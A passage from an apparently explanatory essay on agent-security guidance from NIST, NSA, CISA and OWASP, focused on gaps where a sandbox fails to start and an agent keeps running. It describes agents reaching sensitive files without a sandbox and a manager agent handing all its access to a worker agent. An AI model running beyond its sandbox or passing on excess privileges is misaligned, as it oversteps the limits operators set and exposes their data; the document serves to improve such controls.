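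The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following this advice strictly would limit the harm from many fallbacks, but not all. A harmless task can run on a machine that holds sensitive files, and the sandbox may be the only thing keeping the agent away from them.

The October document from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and its ten practices are voluntary. Its technical controls include strict lists of allowed network addresses and a written policy for responding to defined scenarios. None of these controls covers a safeguard that fails to start, but a company could make that one of its scenarios. The document defines a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Running an agent for a week without a sandbox seems to qualify even if the agent did nothing wrong,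 which gives operators a reason to record the lapse.

OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The list focuses on attacks and excessive authority. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes its principle of "least agency" as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. ASI03, the entry on identity and privilege abuse, is the closest to the rule on sub-agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* summarises one pattern of this abuse, in which a powerful manager agent gives all of its own access to a worker with a narrow task. Least agency helps an operator choose the requested policy, but it doesn't ensure that the running system stays within that policy when something breaks.

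NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) consists mostly of questions, such as how to identify an agent and how to revoke its keys. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, and it is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

A rule on fallback probably fits best in a third project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, which adapts the institute's catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. It has so far released an outline only for predictive AI, so the agent overlays could still specify what an agent must do when a required control can't start.
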